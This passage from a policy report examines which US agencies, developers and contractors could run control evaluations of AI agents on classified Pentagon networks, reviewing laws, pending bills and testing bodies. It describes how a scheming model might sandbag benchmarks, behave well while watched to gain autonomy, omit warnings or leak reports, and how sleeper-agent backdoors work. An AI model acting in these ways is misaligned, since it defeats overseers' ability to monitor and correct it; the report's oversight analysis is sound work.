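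The assessments will come late even if the Pentagon meets every deadline. The final deadline is 20 months after the Pentagon announced its May 2026 agreements for classified networks, and Michael says the leading model changes every month. A framework that required testing only one version of a model would be out of date before the team finished. The framework must set time periods for validating models, so the team could use it to require retests after an update or a change in permissions.

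### The strategy of January 2026

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy as a memo on January 9, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote his statements in the memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The case for this is about military competition. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that defence officials want AI to shorten the time US forces take to make decisions, because opposing forces will be trying to do the same. On this view, waiting is also dangerous, because a command that tests a model for six months has to use older tools during that time, and an enemy may use the time better.

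That is a good argument against slow tests but a weak one against control evaluations, because the people who run them already assume that alignment is imperfect. If the Pentagon accepts models whose goals it can't vouch for, it depends more on permissions, monitoring and the off switch, so it has more reason to check whether they work. The memo's comparison is also hard to check, since nobody has quantified either risk for a model on a classified network.

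Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research replied to the strategy that month in *Keep AI Testing Defense-Worthy*, published by Lawfare. Apollo had already argued for testing under the new act in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act*, which came out in December 2025, before the Senate had voted on the bill. There Apollo wrote that section 1533 closely reflected its own work, and repeated the recommendations of its October memo. It also linked the steering committee's work on human override to governability, and section 6603's standards for trustworthiness to reliability. All of this is compatible with the act, which doesn't require any of it.

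A secretary's memo can change the department's own rules but can't waive a statute, so the assessments under section 1533 remain due whatever the strategy's priorities. But Congress left most of the framework's contents to the department, and officials who share those priorities could lawfully write one that requires only very brief assessments.

Section 1513 of the same act covers security standards for AI contractors, including protection against insider threats and tampering. It requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to press the Pentagon to do this rigorously.

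A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary waive its senior-level review for urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the department must notify the defence committees of any such waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form, with its reasons and the expected duration. Section 1533 has no similar rule for an AI model used without a test. Adding one would take little effort, and it would at least let the committees see how often the department put speed ahead of testing.

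The White House has since pushed for speed as well. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. The deadline fell in early October, about eight months before the assessment framework is due. The new purchasing rules may therefore take effect before there is agreement on which tests a model should have to pass.

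### The defence bill for 2027

A pending bill would set a target of having AI systems running on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. In the May 2026 subcommittee version of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 1512 on "rapid deployment" of AI models would require the CDAO to create a framework for evaluating, authorising and deploying AI systems on those platforms, at several levels of classification. The Pentagon would also have to integrate the framework with the AI cybersecurity policy that Congress ordered in section 1512 of the 2026 act.

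A control evaluation could fit within thirty days, though the schedule would be tight. At two hours per attempt, as in the earlier example, 300 attempts take 600 hours. Four full-time red-teamers could finish them in just under four weeks, and twelve could cover three forbidden outcomes in the same time. But the test network, clearances and scoring rules would have to be ready before the model's release, and there would be almost no time to fix a fault and test again.

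The draft includes "adversarial testing" under security testing, where the adversary is usually an outsider attacking the system. The term could also cover a red team that plays the role of the model, but that is not the obvious reading. The framework would also have to comply with existing test and evaluation rules, so the 30-day target would not override them.

The reporting requirements worry me less for what they include than for what they leave out.

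The CDAO would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, and report to Congress every year on progress towards the 30-day goal. It would not have to report what the tests found, so an official could look successful under this section by testing quickly, even if the tests found nothing.

Section 1512 would cover only centrally managed platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil. An assistant that one office runs for a single mission would fall outside it, much as it falls outside the 500-user rule. Another section of the House Armed Services Committee draft would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including weaknesses that could lead to "unauthorized or unintended behavior". The programme could give red teams realistic ideas, but mostly after a system was already in use.

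The House committee kept the rapid deployment framework in the bill it approved on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* summarizes the bill and mentions the incident programme but not the framework, so it is unclear whether the framework survived.

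In the Senate, the armed services committee voted 18 to 9 in June for a different version, which would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The bill's rules for autonomous weapons and military AI emphasise human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On July 14 a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on October 6, so the final text was probably still open then.

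### Other pending bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, has the strongest language on safeguards. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Under section 703, the intelligence agencies would review their AI testing methods and keep them in line with what the systems can do. Within a year, the Director of National Intelligence would have to review how AI agents identify themselves and get access to information, and whether officials can trace an agent's actions to a cleared person.

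Until that review was complete, the Director could not let outside departments use the intelligence community's information in AI agents. This could delay such use, but the bill requires only that the review be finished, not that the agents pass a test. It also would not stop the intelligence agencies from running their own agents. Later guidance would have to consider logging, ways to reverse unauthorised actions, continuous monitoring and the detection of failed safeguards. A control evaluation could directly check all of these, but the bill does not require one.

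Section 705 of the same bill would make the agencies send Congress regular classified reports on new uses of AI they were considering. Each report would cover the tests they had done, the tests they still needed and whether they had the money for them. Section 704 would open a test facility at the NSA to outside researchers.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in the U.S. Senate on June 2, 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would apply to "high-consequence" uses, such as support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, and autonomous weapons. Before any of these went into operation, an official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic developmental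 and operational testing, including "adversarial conditions where feasible".

This bill would come closest to giving a control evaluation the authority it needs to delay deployment. The department would have to complete the tests before approval, and would normally have to send Congress a summary 15 days before the first deployment in each category. But the official could approve a system that had been tested only against enemy interference, without anyone playing the part of a model trying to get around its safeguards. The hypothetical assistant might again not be covered, unless its summaries supported lethal targeting or the Secretary added its kind of work to the list of covered uses.

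Gillibrand's bill would also require AI contractors to report troubling behaviour by their models, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. The deadline would be seven days, or 72 hours if a model tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a system.

She and Banks also sponsor the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, probably S. 5601. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, along with any past evasions of safeguards or unprompted autonomous actions, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. Vincent mentions no testing requirement, but the disclosures would still help a red team, which could start from what the model had already done elsewhere.

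## Which US government bodies could run one?

No US government body clearly meets all six requirements for testing an AI deployment on a classified network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the broadest experience of testing frontier models, but it is small and can't delay a deployment. The NSA has cleared staff and great skill at hacking, but it also wants to use the models. The Pentagon's testing offices know the missions, but the most independent one was told in 2025 to cut about half its staff. No law assigns the job, so an agency that wanted a control evaluation would probably have to borrow people from several of these bodies.

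The ratings below are judgements from public evidence, and classified arrangements could change some of them.

| Body | Clearance | Access to the deployed model | Red-team skill | Mission knowledge | Independence | Authority to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, with its TRAINS taskforce | Probably | Only if the agency grants it | Strong on what models can do | Through taskforce members | Fairly good, but under pressure | None |
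| NSA | Yes | Good on its own networks | Strong in cyber operations | Strong in intelligence work | Weak when it tests its own deployments | None under the June order |
| CDAO | Yes | Good on platforms it runs | Unclear | Good | Weak | Over its own platforms |
| Operational test office | Yes | Through programmes it oversees | Would have to borrow a team | Good, through the armed services | Strong | Limited to major programmes |
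| Military cyber red teams | Yes | By invitation | Strong on networks, less so on AI | Partial | Depends on who asks for the test | None |

### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI is a small centre within NIST that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that fits the new name, telling agencies to write "super intelligence"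 instead of "artificial intelligence".

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the public could not yet use. Developers often supply a version with "reduced or removed safeguards". Safeguards here are the restrictions that make a model refuse dangerous requests, not the permissions, monitoring and reviewers that an agency puts around it. With fewer or no refusals, testers can find out how much a model knows about hacking or chemical weapons. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* calls these its "unmitigated capabilities".

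Most of what CAISI has described in public is therefore capability evaluation. One example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested were generally about 50 percent accurate, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. DualChem addresses the risk that a person will misuse a compliant model, whereas a control evaluation addresses the risk that the model itself will cause harm, even if the people using it are entirely loyal.

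CAISI has also evaluated the accuracy, security and cost of Chinese models from DeepSeek. In July, NIST launched a separate platform that grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Neither the DeepSeek evaluation nor the platform tests an agency's safeguards.

CAISI came closest to the subject in October 2026, when it issued guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on what they call control incidents. In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant real-world action that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system (NSA, 2026). The guidance covers how to prepare for incidents during training and testing, and how to detect, contain and report them. A team running a control evaluation would need such plans in case its own test went wrong, but the plans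 would not measure how often the safeguards would prevent an incident.

ExecutiveGov adds that the guidance draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models "and their safeguards". "Safeguards" could include monitoring and permissions, or only the models' refusals. None of these public accounts describes a red team acting as a hostile model to test an agency's reviewers and off switch. CAISI may have run such a test in a classified setting without announcing it.

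CAISI would still be useful to a control evaluation. An organization that has tested the model without its refusals is well placed to judge whether the red team is as capable as the model, and whether that remains true after the model is updated.

Clearance is probably not a serious obstacle, because the May agreements allow testing in classified environments. However, such a test may be quite different from a test of a classified deployment. For example, CAISI might test a model on a secure computer because the test questions about weapons are secret, but that test would not include the analysts, mailboxes and night-shift reviewers of the real network.

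CAISI's agreements with five developers don't provide all the access it would need to evaluate a model as the military would use it. A developer can hand over the model, but only the agency deploying it can supply its permissions, its reviewers' instructions and a copy of its network. The five developers also don't include Reflection, which the Pentagon cleared in May to deploy its models on classified networks. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI supports AI evaluation for the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer. The Pentagon could sign a similar agreement.

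CAISI would have to get mission knowledge from elsewhere in government, and it could do so through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce in November 2024. The first members included the CDAO, the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

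Members contribute experts and technical facilities to the taskforce, whose remit includes joint red-teaming exercises. It covers subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. To evaluate the hypothetical assistant on a Secret network, it could draw on CDAO staff who know how reports move between desks and NSA staff who know how someone might steal them. TRAINS is the closest the government has to an existing team for a control evaluation. But its experts come from agencies that have other work, and NIST's description mentions no authority over what those agencies deploy.

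CAISI's independence is harder to judge. It neither sells models nor runs the networks, but it is the industry's main point of contact in government and depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models. This gives it some reason to avoid embarrassing them.

The White House may also put pressure on CAISI. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but the risk of softened findings matters more for a control evaluation, because the White House is also pressing agencies to deploy models quickly.

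CAISI needs the money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In the earlier example, 300 attempts at a single forbidden outcome took 600 hours of red-team work. CAISI might manage a few tests of that size each year alongside its other duties, but it could not retest every deployment whenever a model changed.

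### The NSA and the order of June 2026

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most secret networks. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave it a central role in the government's testing of frontier models. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order with comments from its researchers.

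Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting other agencies, develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director, also after consultation, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

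Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out requiring a licence or prior approval to release a model. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted to learn about upcoming models without creating a formal approval process.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking powers in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but has not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined, although a top agency official said the NSA wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

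A cyber benchmark measures hacking skill, so it is not a control evaluation, however good the people who run it are. Suppose one model solves 90 of a benchmark's 100 hacking tasks and another solves 10. An office then lets the weaker model send email on a Secret network, and puts the stronger one in a sealed environment where a person approves every command. The weaker model could leak a report with one message, without hacking anything, while the stronger one might find it very hard to do any damage. The benchmark could not have revealed this because it included no mailbox, reviewer or off switch.

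The score could also be too low, because a scheming model might underperform on purpose. The office could then choose a red team that is too weak.

The NSA's scores would still help an office that used them carefully. The office could start testing where its most capable models have the widest permissions, and it could require a red team that solves at least as many of the benchmark's tasks as the model does. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, though a cleared team inside government should be able to get the assessments more easily than an outside laboratory.

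Classification makes the benchmark harder to check. James Sanders of CNAS calls classifying it unusual because evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, even for cyber risks. He adds that a secret process requires more trust that officials are choosing the right models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that high-stakes AI outputs call for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

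Sanders also observes that the order covers only cyber risks, and only models that a company plans to release externally. A version made for a Secret network might never be released more widely, so it could miss the 30-day window. Even if the NSA had tested the public version, someone would have to check how much the classified version differed from it.

Other NSA work concerns the networks where the Pentagon uses AI, which the order has little to do with. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, set up a joint task force in 2026 to get commercial AI models onto their most classified networks. The task force will assess how to deploy the models there safely, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three people familiar with the effort. A Cyber Command officer leads the work, and most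 of the technical expertise will come from the NSA's AI Security Center (now the Super Intelligence Security Center).

This task force is probably the best placed of these bodies to run a control evaluation soon. It has cleared people, the right networks and some of the government's best hackers, and its job already includes deciding what safe deployment means. It could copy part of a network, then have one group play the model and another run the safeguards. But The Decoder doesn't describe any such test, and the task force could just as well assess safe deployment through security paperwork and a cyber benchmark.

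The task force's main weakness is its lack of independence. It exists to speed up deployment, and the organisations that would run the test also want the tools. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI is becoming essential to offensive and defensive cyber operations. If he is right, a failed test would deprive Cyber Command of something it badly wants. Its officers would be under pressure to treat a failure as a minor problem, though they wouldn't necessarily hide it.

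The task force could reduce that pressure by asking CAISI or the Pentagon's operational test office to do the scoring. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls it a "mystery" that CAISI is not at least a co-leader of the June order's work, given its experience. He adds that putting an intelligence agency at the centre may worry allies considering American AI. His argument is about public releases, but an independent scorer would also make results from the NSA's own networks more credible.

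### The Pentagon's own testers

The CDAO has the best access of any Pentagon tester to the models on the department's shared platforms, because it runs GenAI.mil. It can see each model's exact version, settings and permissions, and it can find people who know what a harmful mistake would look like. It also leads the cross-functional team that must write the department's assessment framework, which could include control evaluations.

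If the CDAO tested GenAI.mil, it would be judging the safeguards on its own system while also wanting to extend that system to secret networks. It could postpone the launch after a bad result, but it would then miss a target its superiors care about. The CDAO would be a more independent tester of an assistant run by another office, though it might know less about the mission.

The department as a whole seems short of testing capacity. In May the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, but *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) finds no matching growth in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal support. One of the four pillars of the June 5 presidential memorandum is assurance, which includes keeping AI systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum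 assigned no office or money to this work.

They also describe a Barrier Removal Board, created under the January AI strategy, that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. This weakens any promise the CDAO might make, because the board could waive control evaluations for an urgent deployment if only department policy required them. This is one reason the wording of the pending bills matters.

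Emil Michael's October order for a study of commercial AI on classified networks could settle who is responsible. The advisers must consider the governance of AI models and whether a new defence agency should take over some digital engineering work, according to MeriTalk. They will also consider whether a security approval from one part of the department could count in the others. Sharing approvals would avoid much duplicated work, but a control evaluation could count elsewhere only if the permissions and safeguards were the same.

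#### The Defense Innovation Unit's harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to propose a common testing system for AI models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined the request, as Peck reported for Military Times. The system, which the unit called a harness, would run any contractor's model through tests tied to particular missions and give decision makers the results in a form they could act on.

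The harness would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and measure the people's workload. It would also simulate stress and failing networks. These features would suit a control evaluation because reviewers often miss things when they are busy or their screens are slow. The unit also wanted to audit AI agents safely, and a record of each action would let a scorer reconstruct how a harmful action got through.

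The request included "automated red-teaming", with hostile prompts and attack patterns as examples. It was meant to address the risk that an enemy's AI might hijack or confuse an American model, not the risk that the American model might itself be hostile. A supplier could probably adapt the same tools, but would have to add the model's real permissions, live reviewers and a way to score harm.

Companies had until March 24 to respond. The request only invited proposals, so it does not show that the unit chose a supplier or that a working harness exists. An agency planning a control evaluation should not count on a harness until the unit shows that it can run a model with the agency's own safeguards in place.

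#### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's most independent tester. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the people developing weapons to judge their own work. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and sends Congress an annual report. By law, a major weapons programme normally can't enter full production until it has completed realistic operational tests and the director has reported on them.

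This is the closest thing the department has to an authority to delay deployment, but it is poorly suited to commercial AI. A chatbot or coding agent has no production line, and the department may acquire it under a prototype agreement rather than as a major weapons programme. Thousands of people could already be using it before anyone asked for a full operational test. The Secretary could extend the office's role by adding it to the cross-functional team or telling other offices to wait for its report.

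The office also has far fewer people than it used to. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut from roughly 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and an end to its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. If it has stayed near that size, it has too few people to oversee the testing of aircraft, ships, missiles and software and also staff large AI red teams.

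A government body without the staff to run a full control evaluation might still be able to referee one. The red team does most of the work, and two or three specialists could score a small test. They would need to understand AI agents well enough to notice when the red team was too weak or the blue team's conditions were too favorable.

Experience with operational testing would help most with the second of these. Kane and Chaudhry describe how US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. They warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can make people too ready to agree. If a red team tampered with one target in a list and gave reviewers ten minutes to study it, the team would learn little about how the reviewers would perform at the pace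 of that first day. Operational testers are used to insisting on realistic conditions, such as tired crews and broken radios.

#### Military cyber red teams

The armed services already have red teams that attack their networks in exercises. The best known is probably Eligible Receiver 97, which probed civilian infrastructure as well as military networks. According to Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, the exercise exposed weak security and a poorly coordinated response, and led to the creation of the task force that later grew into Cyber Command.

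Much of this experience would be useful for testing the invented assistant. A cyber red team would soon notice that the assistant could read a folder it didn't need, or that an old password gave it more access than anyone intended. The team would also know how to stop an exercise before it damaged a real system, and how to write up a weakness so somebody can fix it.

But these teams usually play an outsider who has to break in, while the assistant starts inside, with permission to read reports, send email and change code. Its most damaging act might be to leave one warning out of a summary, which takes no hacking. To imitate that, the red team needs someone who understands the intelligence and can write a summary that looks complete to a busy analyst. A model can also work much faster than a person, and many copies can run at once. A human team making one attempt every two hours could miss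 weaknesses that appear only when the assistant makes thousands of small changes in a day.

An agency could therefore build its red team around a military one and add AI specialists and a few people from the mission. The extra people would need clearances, and the exercise would need longer preparation than a normal network test. The team's independence would depend largely on who asked for it. If the office that owns the assistant sets the rules, it can leave its weakest safeguard out of the test.

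#### The people who use the agents

Military units also supervise their own AI agents, but this supervision is not a control evaluation. Army Cyber Command has been building agents since April 2026 for work that includes defending networks and attacking an enemy's. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work every day and retrain them when necessary. For now, a human is involved in all of this work, and the command gives agents more autonomy as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

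This is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker against scheming, because a model that hid its aims would also do good work while people were checking, and so earn more autonomy. A month of harmless work also doesn't show whether the reviewers would have noticed a harmful action, since there may not have been any. A red team could test this by inserting harmful actions into the same stream of work before each increase in autonomy. MeriTalk's account does not mention such a test.

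### A new office, or more for the existing ones?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal by Evan Miyazono for a new AI Security Office with its own red and blue teams and $250 million for a pilot. The office would look for "sleeper agents", models that somebody has tampered with so that they behave normally until a trigger makes them do harm. This is sabotage rather than misalignment, but an agency that deployed a sabotaged or misaligned model would depend on the same permissions, monitoring and off switch to contain it.

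The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would choose the director. One deputy would come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run the red and blue teams, and another from NIST to deal with developers and standards bodies. The office would have at most 200 staff and spend about 80 percent of its money outside government. Within 60 days it would sign 14 contracts of $10 million each with red and blue teams, and three of $15 million each for secure computing. These contracts would account for $185 million of the pilot's budget. The teams would hold their main exercise by day 150.

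Miyazono calls CAISI's and the Pentagon's work vital but is not sure that they have the remit, resources or flexibility for such a broad effort. He thinks TrojAI, an intelligence research programme, studies exactly the right problem, but on too small a scale and without working closely enough with the leading developers. He appears to have written this in 2025, before CAISI's new agreements and the June order, which have widened the government's access to models without obviously giving CAISI much more money.

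In theory, the new office would do well on skill, clearance and secure facilities. Its independence is less certain. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, whose department is a major user of the models, would chair its executive committee. Miyazono's list of possible blue-team members also includes safety staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The director could certify models, but certification would not delay deployment unless agencies were required to wait for it.

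The pilot would also not be a control evaluation. Its red team would play an outside attacker, trying to tamper with training data and gain access to developers' systems. Nobody would play a model deployed on an agency's network while that agency's reviewers tried to catch it. The office could add such a test later, and its secure computers and contracts would make that easier.

The money could instead go to existing bodies. The pilot alone would cost as much as 25 years of CAISI's present funding. CAISI already has agreements with five developers, and the TRAINS taskforce connects it with the CDAO, the NSA and the national laboratories. A new office would have to build many of those relationships while competing with these bodies for the same scarce specialists. Miyazono's timetable also assumes that the office would get its money and leaders within 30 days, which would be quick for a new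 government body.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for evaluating models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI and the alliance's members would probably rather deal with a voluntary partner than a regulator, so their support is better evidence that CAISI is convenient for industry than that it would test models rigorously.

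Miyazono's argument about remit is stronger. More money would give CAISI more testers, but it would not give them access to the Pentagon's networks or require an office to wait for their results. A new body could have the same problem. In October 2026 Trump put four officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and Emil Michael, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. The force could press agencies to cooperate, but Michael also leads much of the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI quickly.

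Using the existing bodies looks cheaper and faster for a first control evaluation. The Pentagon could choose one agent on one classified network and give a joint team from CAISI, the NSA and a military red team the same access as the agent. The operational test office could score the results. This would not require a $250 million pilot, but a senior official would have to order it and withhold the agent's wider permissions until the result is in. The case for a new office would be much stronger if the existing bodies tried this and could not get the access, or if the office that owned the agent went ahead regardless of what they found.

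## Could developers, contractors or independent evaluators run one?

None of these groups could run a credible control evaluation alone. Developers know their models best but would be judging products they sell. Many contractors and government-funded laboratories have staff with security clearances, though some have a stake in the systems they would test. Independent evaluators specialise in misaligned AI but may not be allowed onto a classified network. A mixed team could solve most of these problems, provided the supplier neither chose nor paid it.

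The ratings below are again judgements from public evidence.

| Tester | Clearance | Access to the deployed model | Red-team skill | Mission knowledge | Independence | Authority to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Some staff | Best for the model, partial for the agency's network | Strong | Limited | Weak | Can refuse to supply the model |
| Commercial contractors | Often | Good where they run the system | Varies | Good | Depends on their other business | None |
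| Research centres and national laboratories | Usually | Only if the agency grants it | Strong in some fields | Good | Fairly good | None |
| Independent evaluators | Unclear | Only if the developer and the agency both grant it | Strong | Weak | Fairly good, but they rely on developers for access | None |

### Developers testing their own models

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some of the terms on which the Pentagon can use the company's models in classified settings. It says the models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI controls. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check how people use a model. OpenAI says it is not supplying models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". It also promised that cleared engineers would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

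Those researchers could be very useful to a red team because they know the model and can discuss the classified deployment. But OpenAI does not say how many there are or what they test, and it does not mention a control evaluation.

The agreement mostly addresses misuse by people. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. A classifier that detects a request to track an American might not detect the invented assistant sending a Secret report to the wrong mailbox, because no user asked for that. The published contract wording requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions, but that requirement comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which probably would not cover an assistant that drafts summaries.

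A control evaluation under these terms would also need two blue teams working together. OpenAI runs the classifiers, while the department presumably sets the permissions and supplies the reviewers. OpenAI could test its classifiers alone, but that would not show whether the duty officer switches the assistant off in time. OpenAI can also update the classifiers, so the office would need notice of each update to decide whether to repeat the test.

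In March 2026, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. It is unclear whether this requirement would stop an NSA red team from testing the model on another office's behalf. The Pentagon's agreements for Levels 6 and 7 came two months later and may have changed the terms.

Much less is clear about other suppliers' classified versions. OpenAI claims that other labs "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but OpenAI competes with those labs and gives no evidence for the claim. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, but that doesn't show that Google, SpaceX or Reflection accepted those terms, or how any of these companies tested the versions they supply.

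Developers have some reason to test well, because customers won't give wide access to models they don't trust. But CNAS points out that developers are competing for market share with hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation at stake, which makes it hard to move scarce staff and computing power to problems that may arise later. A developer should therefore advise the red team and help the blue team, but someone else should score the results.

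Developers, unlike CAISI, can withhold the model. OpenAI says it will not deploy without its safeguards and could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Withholding a model could be expensive, as Anthropic's case shows.

### Contractors, research centres and national laboratories

To do classified work, a company needs clearances for its staff and a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it can trust the company itself with classified information. Only an agency or an already cleared contractor can start the process, by sponsoring the company for work that requires access. The government then examines the company's ownership and any foreign influence, and clears its senior managers. The company needs further approval to store classified material on its own premises. Large defence firms did this long ago, but a small research group could spend months on it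 before its first test.

For the large firms, independence is the harder requirement. Federal purchasing rules restrict organisational conflicts of interest, such as when a firm writes the requirements for a contract and then bids for it, or learns a competitor's secrets through government work and uses them in a later bid. In a control evaluation, the most likely conflict is a firm judging its own product or a partner's. Palantir operates Maven, for example, so it should not score a test of Maven's safeguards, although its engineers would have to help the blue team. The government can exclude a firm with a conflict or require it to keep the staff involved separate. Separation protects a competitor's secrets fairly well but does less for objectivity, because the company still loses money if its product fails.

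Accenture's ties to Anthropic are a complicated example. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outside firm that works inside the company to evaluate and red-team models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

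Accenture's people also work on Pentagon systems. In a test of Claude on a classified network, Accenture could draw on its knowledge of the model and its experience with the department, a combination few organisations have. But a bad result could embarrass both a business partner and a customer.

Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), including some run by RAND and MITRE, look like a better fit. They work for the government under long-term arrangements, get closer access to government data than ordinary contractors, and generally may not compete with companies for government contracts. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs.

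Several of these institutions have worked on AI red-teaming. In a 2024 RAND study, teams planned mock biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting in 2024.

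None of these was a control evaluation. RAND and the nuclear agency examined what a malicious person could get from a model, and ATLAS mainly covers attacks by outsiders. But the nuclear work shows that a developer and cleared government specialists can test a commercial model together without making the details public. An FFRDC could build on that experience, with help from people who know how AI agents behave. The agency would have to avoid a centre that had helped design the network under test, because that centre would be judging its own advice.

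### Independent evaluators and access to model internals

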